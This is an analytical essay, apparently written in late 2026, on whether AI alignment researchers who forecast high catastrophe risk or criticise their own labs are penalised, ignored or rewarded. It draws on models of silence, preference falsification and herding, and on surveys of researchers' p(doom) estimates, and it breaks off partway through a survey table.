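# Social penalties on alignment researchers who forecast high AI risk or failure

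## What would count as a penalty, and for saying what

A researcher at an AI company might say publicly that the technology has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and that the company has no plan to prevent it. Colleagues may then stop listening to the researcher, and the employer may take away a project or fire them. The researcher may also face no consequences, or become better known and more sought after.

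Evan Hubinger said almost exactly this in September 2026. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. We need to establish what such statements claim and what would count as a penalty before we can ask whether people in his position are penalized for making them.

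### The researchers and their numbers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. A common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists still largely don't understand what goals today's systems have, if any. In practice, much of the research therefore aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). So a researcher can make steady progress on behaviour and still expect the larger effort to fail.

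Few people do this work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counted about 600 full-time technical staff at 67 active organisations in AI safety, a slightly wider field. They work at companies (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI), non-profits such as METR (which measures what AI models can do), university groups at MIT and Stanford, and government bodies, the largest being Britain's AI Security Institute with 50. He estimated the figures from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and said he might be undercounting the big companies. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

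By McAleese's figures, only about one in seven of these people worked at the three laboratories just named. Even if the true share is double that, most people in the field would not be criticising their own employer if they criticised a frontier laboratory, though some will depend on one for funding or model access. Reputations also spread quickly in a field this small.

Researchers often summarize their outlook as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a subjective judgement, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes figures of 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann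 LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it comes from people answering different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the death of every human, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any lasting influence over where civilisation goes. The time span and conditions also vary. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists among the term's possible meanings that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, supposing that someone does.

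Matching figures can be as misleading as differing ones. Joe Carlsmith also gave a figure of "over 10 percent", in a note he added in 2022 to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His figure is for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which allows almost fifty years and includes outcomes that people survive. Hubinger's claim is far more alarming because his figure is for everyone dying within ten years.

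One person can give several estimates of AI risk. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave 22 percent for an AI takeover, 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future over the same ten years. A journalist could print any of these as his p(doom). In September 2026 he described the risk in words rather than a number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anyone testing whether people with high estimates fare worse therefore has to check that the estimates are current and refer to the same event over the same period.

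### What the person said, and where

The researcher in the opening example made two kinds of statement. In saying "one in ten", the researcher gave a general forecast of the chance that advanced AI will cause catastrophe, without blaming any particular employer. "The company has no plan" is criticism of the researcher's own laboratory. Disclosure is a third category. It means passing non-public information to outsiders, whatever the motive, and a person can do it without forecasting or criticising anything.

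The setting also matters, because a post that millions of people read may do the employer a good deal of harm, while a remark in a staff meeting does it none outside the company. Someone who is leaving no longer has a job to lose, but may still have money at stake. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Inside the organisation | In public while employed | On leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| General forecast | Tells a team meeting that catastrophe is more likely than not | Gives a p(doom) of 30 percent in an interview | Repeats the number in a farewell post |
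| Criticism of one's own laboratory | Writes to management that the safety plan will not work | Posts that the employer has no workable plan | Blames the employer's conduct for the resignation |
| Disclosure | Does not arise: colleagues are not outsiders | Sends an unpublished test result to a reporter or regulator | Describes confidential work to a newspaper afterwards |

Employers' grounds for objecting differ greatly from row to row. Almost any company forbids disclosure, and one that dismisses someone for it can cite a rule unrelated to the person's views about AI. A general forecast usually breaks no rule, and at some laboratories it doesn't contradict the chief executive either. Amodei's own range starts at 10 percent, so an Anthropic employee who says "over 10 percent" roughly agrees with him, while an employee of LeCun's company who said the same would contradict its founder. If Hubinger's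 statement put him at any risk with his employer, the risk came from his remark about the missing plan. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the full text, in which he softened that remark by also writing that he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

Two contract terms belong in the right-hand column. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, often even after the person has left. Vested equity is company shares or units that an employee has already earned. An employer that can threaten former employees' vested equity can pressure them to comply with a non-disparagement clause.

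### Kinds of penalty

A credibility penalty occurs when listeners trust or consult a person less because of a forecast, by more than its accuracy or reasoning warrants. Suppose two engineers report the same flaw in a safety test, a month apart. The first has said publicly that her p(doom) is 60 percent, and her managers attribute her report to nerves. When her colleague reports the flaw, they fix it. This resembles what philosophers call testimonial injustice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes as prejudice leading a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The standard examples involve prejudice against a social group. The engineer's case is harder to judge because she is doubted for an opinion, and opinions, unlike group membership, are sometimes good evidence about a person's judgement.

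A researcher suffers a loyalty penalty when she loses duties, pay, trust or her job because people took her statement as disloyal. This can happen even if everyone believes her. For example, a researcher might tell a podcast that her laboratory's safety plan is inadequate. Her manager might privately agree but still remove her from the next model launch because he no longer trusts her to keep quiet about it.

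Retaliation is an adverse act that an employer commits because someone raised a concern. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American federal law against job discrimination, counts any act that might deter a reasonable person from complaining. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers* on the subject gives examples from the courts: excluding an employee from a weekly training lunch that helps with advancement can qualify, while a temporary move from an office to a cubicle did not. Complaints about AI risk fall outside these laws, so the test is only an analogy here, but it helps with cases in which someone keeps their job and is no longer invited to meetings.

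Researchers can censor themselves before anyone penalizes them. A researcher who privately believes that catastrophe is more likely than not might tell a conference that the risk is "worth taking seriously", because he expects trouble if he says more. This is self-censorship because of his reason for holding back, whether or not the trouble would have come. Kováts and Rónay, in *Self-censorship in academia*, list four kinds of motive for staying silent: fear of sanctions, a belief that speaking would change nothing, the wish to protect others, and personal convenience. Only the fear of sanctions points to a penalty. Sharvit, Bar-Tal and colleagues, in *Self-Censorship Orientation*, restrict the term to silence "in absence of formal obstacles". By that definition, a former employee who keeps quiet because of a non-disparagement clause is not censoring herself, since the clause is a formal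 obstacle.

### When people are right to listen less

Forecasters can deserve to lose credibility, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a listener considers two forecasters equally reliable. One gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe by a certain year, the other 10 percent. The year passes and nothing happens. The first had given that outcome a chance of 0.1 and the second 0.9, so the listener should now favour the second by nine to one. Had the two forecasts been 10 percent and 1 percent, the ratio would be 0.90 to 0.99, and the quiet year would hardly separate them. People who mock a 10 percent forecaster because the world is still here are taking away far more than the evidence allows. (Forecasts of extinction also have the peculiarity that nobody will be around to give credit for a correct one, so the record can only ever count against the pessimist.)

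Poor reasoning is another fair ground for criticism, but a rough number isn't by itself poor reasoning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgement. A listener can fairly ask what event the number describes and what would change it. An estimate with four significant figures, such as 99.99 percent, needs more defending than "somewhere above ten".

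Disagreement alone is not a penalty either. A sceptic who considers an alarming forecast and rejects it has not wronged the forecaster. Experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control over AI is, and some call it implausible, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Criticism of a researcher's motives is harder to classify. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. A company's interest in making its product sound powerful justifies some caution about what its staff say. But that interest has no bearing on whether the company has a plan, which people can investigate whatever Hubinger's motives were.

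### What would show a penalty

A researcher was penalized for speaking if they would have been better off keeping quiet. Nobody can observe the same researcher both speaking and keeping quiet, so the closest substitute is to compare them with people who kept quiet and who had the same employer, a similar job and similar performance reviews in the same year.

Suppose twenty researchers criticise their laboratory and five of them are gone within a year. If a fifth of their silent colleagues also left that year, four of the five departures would be expected anyway, and with so few people the remaining one could easily be chance. Turnover figures for alignment staff at frontier laboratories do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot make this comparison with real data. Seniority complicates it further. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the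 employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, those who speak up will tend to be senior, and senior people differ from junior ones in job security and savings whether they speak up or not.

Comparing cases can reveal a penalty that no single case would show. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ethics boards that received research proposals identical except for the group whose treatment was in question. The boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than proposals to test for discrimination against women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them unevenly, so someone who saw only one rejection letter would have had no grounds for complaint. A similar test for a credibility penalty would show people the same technical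 argument under the names of a pessimist and an optimist.

When there is only one case to examine, we have to rely on weaker evidence. The EEOC accepts several kinds in support of a retaliation claim, such as suspiciously close timing, statements that reveal a motive, milder treatment of others who did the same thing, and proof that the employer's stated reason was false. It also considers evidence against the claim, such as that the employer didn't know about the complaint or would have acted the same way regardless. Timing is the evidence outsiders most often have, but it is weak on its own. A dismissal a week after a critical memo may have been caused by the memo, and a manager's email about the memo or a false explanation for the dismissal would help establish whether it was.

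Evidence of this sort repeatedly misses people who stay silent. Kováts and Rónay describe self-censorship as hidden and often indistinguishable from having no opinion. When the departing Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon claimed that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press" while voicing fear in private, outsiders had no way to count them. This produces a selection effect, meaning that the cases we see differ from those we don't, and it can make speaking look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If only people with savings and strong reputations dare to speak, the visible cases will make speaking look safer than it is for everyone else. But newspapers are more likely to report a dismissal than a case where nothing happened, which makes speaking look more dangerous.

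Employers give other reasons, such as performance, a reorganisation or a breach of confidentiality, and sometimes those reasons are true. Someone who raises a concern can also be bad at their job, and is badly placed to judge whether they are. Clark and colleagues observe that scholars whose work deserved rejection can sincerely believe they were censored, and some people who lose their jobs must be similarly mistaken about the reason.

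Researchers who leave might also have left anyway. A researcher who concludes that the laboratory's plan will fail has less reason to stay. That conclusion leads her both to speak out and to resign, so the two would go together even at a company that punished nobody. But an employer can also shrink someone's job until the person resigns, and the record will then show a voluntary departure.

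## Theories of why pessimists might be punished, ignored or rewarded

A researcher who decides that her laboratory's safety plan will fail can resign, or she can stay and complain. The economist Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called these responses exit and voice. He assumed that people who feel no loyalty generally lose nothing by leaving, whereas complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. Loyalty delays leaving, so people complain first, and managers have a reason to listen because those people might still leave.

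A researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory may give up unvested shares and access to models that outsiders can't study. Her employer can therefore discourage complaints by punishing them or by making her threat to leave hard to believe.

Hirschman also described a milder response than dismissal, using an insider's account of officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Lyndon Johnson's circle let the doubter become a kind of official dissenter. This eased the doubter's conscience but made his position predictable, so colleagues could discount it in advance. If AI companies treat their pessimists this way, the critics who stay will keep their jobs but have little influence on decisions. Counting dismissals would miss this, so we would have to check whether their objections ever delayed a release or changed a plan.

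### Why employees keep quiet

Many employees neither leave nor complain. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that the cause lies largely in the organisation, and that staff come to share a belief that speaking up is unwise. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper, they trace this to managers' fear of negative feedback and to some beliefs that managers rarely state, for instance that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way make decisions centrally, seldom ask for views, and assume that anyone who objects to a change feels personally threatened by it. Staff talk to each other and conclude that objecting is dangerous or pointless, and top management may then mistake their silence for agreement.

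Punishment need not be common for this to happen. In one of their examples, an employee voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the dissent was the cause. They tell others, and before long people believe that the company punishes critics.

Their evidence that silence is widespread is thin but plausible. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with working business students, 85 percent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, who interviewed 40 full-time employees, so the two 85 percent figures probably come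 from the same 40 people. That sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about AI companies, but the evidence does suggest that silence at work is ordinary and that a quiet safety team needs no explanation specific to AI.

Morrison and Milliken's account implies that employees will overestimate the danger of speaking up. One could test this by asking a laboratory's staff how many of its last twenty critics suffered for their criticism, then comparing the guesses with what happened. Morrison and Milliken also argue that managers find criticism less accurate and less legitimate when it comes from subordinates, which would be a credibility penalty based on rank. Experiments on people who deliver bad news are relevant to this claim.

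### What people say and what they believe

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why the Iranian Revolution surprised almost everyone. Sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Kuran's answer was that people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification, and he modelled the choice as a sum of two benefits:

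V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the position a person would take in a secret ballot and y is the position she takes in public. R is the reputation she gains from taking position y, and it grows with the share of people who already say the same. N is the satisfaction of being honest, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. She says what she believes when honesty is worth more to her than the approval she would get for saying something else. If the opposition starts to look slightly bigger, R shifts for everyone at once, so a few more people speak out and the opposition looks bigger still.

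Kuran leaves the benefit of changing the government out of a citizen's decision to speak, because one citizen among millions can't expect to change it. That assumption fits alignment research less well, because a senior researcher in a field with a few hundred technical staff may reasonably think her words will change something. This gives her a reason to speak that Kuran's citizen lacks.

Kuran's model concerns preferences, but a p(doom) is a belief. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) call misstating a belief "knowledge falsification". A researcher does this if she privately puts her p(doom) at 40 percent but tells a reporter 10 percent. If she also pretends to favour building the next model quickly, she is falsifying a preference.

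People can also publicly overstate how likely they think an outcome is. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, said publicly that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. One test for social pressure is to compare the risk estimates researchers give under their own names with those they give anonymously. Lower estimates in public would point to pressure against pessimists, and higher ones to pressure in their favour. An anonymous survey only approximates private preference, which Kuran defines in his later book, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, as what a person would express "in the absence of social pressures".

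### One hundred people in a square

Kuran's bandwagon can stall for reasons that have little to do with what people think. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows this with an imaginary crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before he will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

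If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first man still breaks his window, but no one joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, by one step, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

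Suppose the hundred people are safety researchers at one company who all privately think its plan is inadequate, and they are deciding whether to say so publicly rather than whether to riot. In the first case they all speak up, but in the second only one does, and outsiders wrongly conclude that the other 99 disagree with her. Their silence is weak evidence of what they believe. They would be just as silent if they did disagree or had never thought about it, so we can't assume they are hiding their views out of fear either.

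This doesn't depend on an artificial row of thresholds. Granovetter's general rule is that the share acting in the next period equals the share of people whose thresholds are at or below the share acting now:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when the share of people acting equals the share whose thresholds have been met (F(r) = r). He also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Under this rule, about four people in a hundred end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all do if it is 13, even though the average person is equally cautious in both groups.

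Granovetter doesn't say where thresholds come from, but he expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, researchers with savings, seniority or standing job offers elsewhere should speak first, and others should follow in bursts. Events in September 2026 roughly fit this pattern. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Hubinger and Marks backed him. So did a third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But people also comment on a subject because it is in the news. To know whether thresholds explain the burst, we would need to know whether these researchers had wanted to speak earlier and held back.

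### Being wrong in company

People may withhold a forecast to protect their reputations even when nobody would resent it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who want to look able in the job market, and found that they may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame". On this view, a shared mistake hurts a reputation less because able people see parts of the same truth and can all be misled by the same surprise, while people without ability err at random.

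An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this can be. Two forecasters speak one after the other, and each has a 50 percent chance of being skilled. Skilled forecasters all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80 percent of the time. The others' forecasts are effectively coin tosses. After events show who was right, listeners revise their estimate of the chance that the second forecaster is skilled.

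| Second forecaster's result | Chance that she is able |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% |
| Right, alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% |

If the second forecaster is wrong, her reputation barely suffers when the first was wrong too, but it is ruined when she was wrong alone. Two able forecasters would have seen the same evidence and agreed, so a disagreement means that at least one forecaster was guessing, and observers will suspect the one who turned out wrong. Being right alone also improves her reputation less than being right along with the first forecaster. If she cared only about her reputation, she would contradict him only when she was about 88 percent sure that he was wrong.

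Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment in the same journal, that this was true only in a special case. Suppose everyone initially thinks a safety plan is 60 percent likely to hold. One expert says it will, but a second expert's test suggests it won't. If each expert's evidence is right 65 percent of the time, the two pieces cancel out and the second expert is back at 60 percent. She then has a 60 percent chance of looking right if she echoes her colleague, but only 40 percent if she reports her own result, so she echoes him and doesn't mention the test.

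In both versions the penalty falls on whoever holds the minority view, whether pessimist or optimist. In a group where most people expect catastrophe, a researcher with a p(doom) of 2 percent has the same reason to move her stated estimate toward the group's. Public forecasts should therefore cluster more tightly than anonymous ones, and they should shift when a respected person changes their forecast. This is easier to test on financial analysts than on AI researchers, because analysts' predictions come true or fail within months.

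### How much a quiet year should cost

One quiet year hardly separates a forecaster who gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from one who gave 1 percent, but many quiet years would. Suppose we start by thinking the two equally likely to be the better calibrated, meaning the one whose probabilities match how often things happen. After the first quiet year, the first forecaster's chance of being the better calibrated is

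0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.476

or about 48 percent, a loss of roughly two points.

If both repeat their forecasts every year, each quiet year multiplies the odds against the first by 0.99/0.90, which is 1.1.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance that the 10 percent forecaster is the better calibrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 31 | 5% |

After ten quiet years we should favour the second forecaster by about 2.6 to one. A pessimist who has said 10 percent every year for a decade fairly loses credibility, but he still has a 28 percent chance of being right, which is far from a refutation. Someone who lowers that chance to 10 percent after a single quiet year has imposed a penalty that the record would justify only after about 23 years.

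A quiet year is even weaker evidence against Hubinger's forecast, because his figure covers a decade. Suppose his figure is 10 percent, a sceptic's is 1 percent for the same decade, and each forecast starts with a 50 percent chance of being the right one. Ten quiet years would lower Hubinger's chance to 48 percent. One quiet year would lower it to about 49.8 percent, if the risk is spread evenly over the decade.

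The calculation assumes that uneventful years are the only evidence. In practice, people also learn from near misses and tests of the models, which can shift the odds in either direction by much more than an uneventful year does. Still, if listeners' trust in a pessimist falls much faster than the calculation implies, and nothing else has happened to explain it, they are imposing a credibility penalty. Kuran and Sunstein note that companies facing costly environmental rules like to bring up the boy who cried wolf. But the boy claimed that a wolf was there, while a forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster expects no disaster nine times out of ten.

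### Why alarm might pay

A frightening forecast might also benefit its author. Kuran and Sunstein build on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. A warning that people hear often comes to mind easily and seems more plausible, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. They repeat it partly because they take other people's belief as evidence and partly because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an "availability cascade" and activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". Their main examples are American scares over risks they consider minor, such as the buried chemical waste at Love Canal and the apple chemical Alar.

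People who publicise a risk can gain attention and money. Every Christmas, American news media report a surge in suicides, although the rate between Thanksgiving and New Year is not unusually high. Some of the stories come from suicide hotlines, which raise funds most easily at the end of the tax year. Kuran and Sunstein don't accuse the hotlines of cynicism, and they allow that the donations may prevent more deaths than the publicity causes. They suspect that most people who publicise risks more or less believe their own warnings, partly because their friends do. A researcher whose organisation depends on donations from worried people has a similar incentive, but this doesn't show that she is insincere or mistaken.

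Status may matter more than money. Kuran and Sunstein describe approval as a subsidy on what people say and disapproval as a tax. For some people, though, general disapproval acts as a subsidy, especially if a dissident community admires them for it and perhaps lets them lead. Hirschman later corrected his own theory in a related way, discussing situations in which the burden of voice becomes a benefit. So a researcher whom strangers mock online may be gaining invitations and job offers from people who share her fears. In return, she avoids challenging the community's own norms, since it might exclude her if she did.

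Kuran and Sunstein also imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters. If AI researchers behave like her, the p(doom) that the same person states should vary with the audience, and may not match what that person believes in either case. Comparing only famous pessimists with everyone else would be a poor test of whether alarm is rewarded, because it leaves out the pessimists nobody noticed.

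The process can also suppress alarm. Kuran and Sunstein write that if people who stress how serious global warming is are treated as fanatics, others who agree will keep quiet, and action on a serious problem will come late. In that case, an availability entrepreneur does the public a service by making the subject safe to discuss. Their theory therefore doesn't settle whether AI pessimists are penalized or rewarded. They may be penalized in a government office and rewarded at a safety non-profit.

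Lichtenberg applies the idea to Coxon, whose resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his post warning that the world was in peril drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown in the meantime, and partly to a cascade. He points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than the other two. Attention also looks like a poor motive for resigning, because Coxon and Sharma left the same company seven months apart with similar messages, and neither could have counted on Coxon's post getting something like a hundred times as many views.

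Companies might profit from alarm more dependably than their employees do. An AI company that calls its next model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which is what customers pay for, whereas a chemical firm gains nothing by announcing that its waste is deadly. This is why some people regard warnings about extinction from a laboratory's staff as marketing. The benefit has limits, since frightened politicians may regulate. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

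The marketing theory also applies only to general forecasts of catastrophe. The claim that "this technology could kill everyone" may impress an investor, but the admission that "we have no plan to stop it" is unlikely to. If laboratories tolerate alarm because it advertises the product, they should be much harder on employees who fault the company than on those who only forecast catastrophe, even when both give the same probability of it. If they punish both equally, they are probably objecting to the pessimism itself.

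## Surveys of what AI researchers believe and what they fear to say

In the herding models, forecasters risk their reputations by departing from the majority. This applies to pessimists only if few researchers share their view. But in a large 2023 survey, roughly four in ten AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more. We know much less about how many of them are afraid to say so.

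### What AI researchers in general expect

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, and AI Impacts counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent.

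Each respondent to the 2023 survey saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the medians, and in it Katja Grace, who led the surveys, defends their methods.

| Event | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
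| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% |

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The inconsistency appears only across the group, since each respondent saw just one version of the question. The 2022 medians showed the same pattern. The answers are rough guesses, as Grace herself says.

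A median of 5 percent can also hide a lot of worried people. Imagine ten researchers whose answers, in percent, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Their median is 5, yet four of the ten said 10 or more, and the average is 16.2. The real answers had much the same shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the average for the first question as 16.2 percent, among 1,321 respondents. The share answering 10 percent or more ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent depending on the question, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). (The top figure must belong to the question about losing control, since the median can't be 5 if more than half of people say at least 10.)

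A researcher who says "10 percent" is therefore not unusual. Hubinger's narrower forecast is harder to compare with the survey answers, because respondents could count outcomes that people survive, and most were given no deadline. Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of what they had in mind. Hubinger's figure is probably well above what most respondents would give for the same event.

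Wording can matter far more than this. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of unlikely events to guide them, the median was 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Grace replies that this has happened only once to her knowledge, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Her reply seems right for the AI researchers, many of whom gave answers well above 5.

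Critics also suspect non-response bias, meaning that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace's evidence against this is fairly good. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median answer, 5 percent, as everyone else. These checks support the median more than the average, which a few very high answers can raise.

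The figures are also old. Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and a year later *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for researchers. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and opinions have probably changed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People with quite different estimates of the risk could favour that, so the result doesn't show how high these researchers think the risk is.

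Another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent. A researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation and still answer "misinformation" because they regard it as certain. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that many researchers take the risk seriously, though few make it their main concern.

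O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as experts on the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts objects to their survey's response rate, which it puts at 4 percent and they put at 7.6 percent. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey, which gives 7.6 percent, and 4,260 were included in the analysis, which gives 4 percent. AI Impacts reports a 15 percent response rate for its own survey, but that counts anyone who answered even one question, so 7.6 percent is the fairer comparison.

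### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain the spread in experts' estimates. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10 percent. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. The fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample, who were about a tenth of the total.

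Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought humans could always switch them off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted more caution.

The first group also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

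Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. His data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field had some respondents read a short argument about AI risk and others an ordinary news article, and their views barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. A sceptic could even attribute concern to unfamiliarity with machine learning, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with its concepts.

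In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These respondents might welcome a talk on AI safety but dismiss a speaker who gave a p(doom) of 50 percent. A pessimist may therefore risk less credibility by raising the subject than by stating her own estimate.

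### People who work on the risk

People who study AI risk for a living give higher estimates. In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism, sent a two-question survey to about 117 of them, and 44 replied. He contacted MIRI's research team and some former OpenAI staff directly, and used contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy to reach people there.

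In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20 percent for a loss caused by too little technical safety research. It was 30 percent for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, and the answers depended heavily on where people worked.

| Affiliation given | Average | Median |
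|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Any organisation except MIRI (22 people, including OpenAI's) | 28% | 26% |
| None (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

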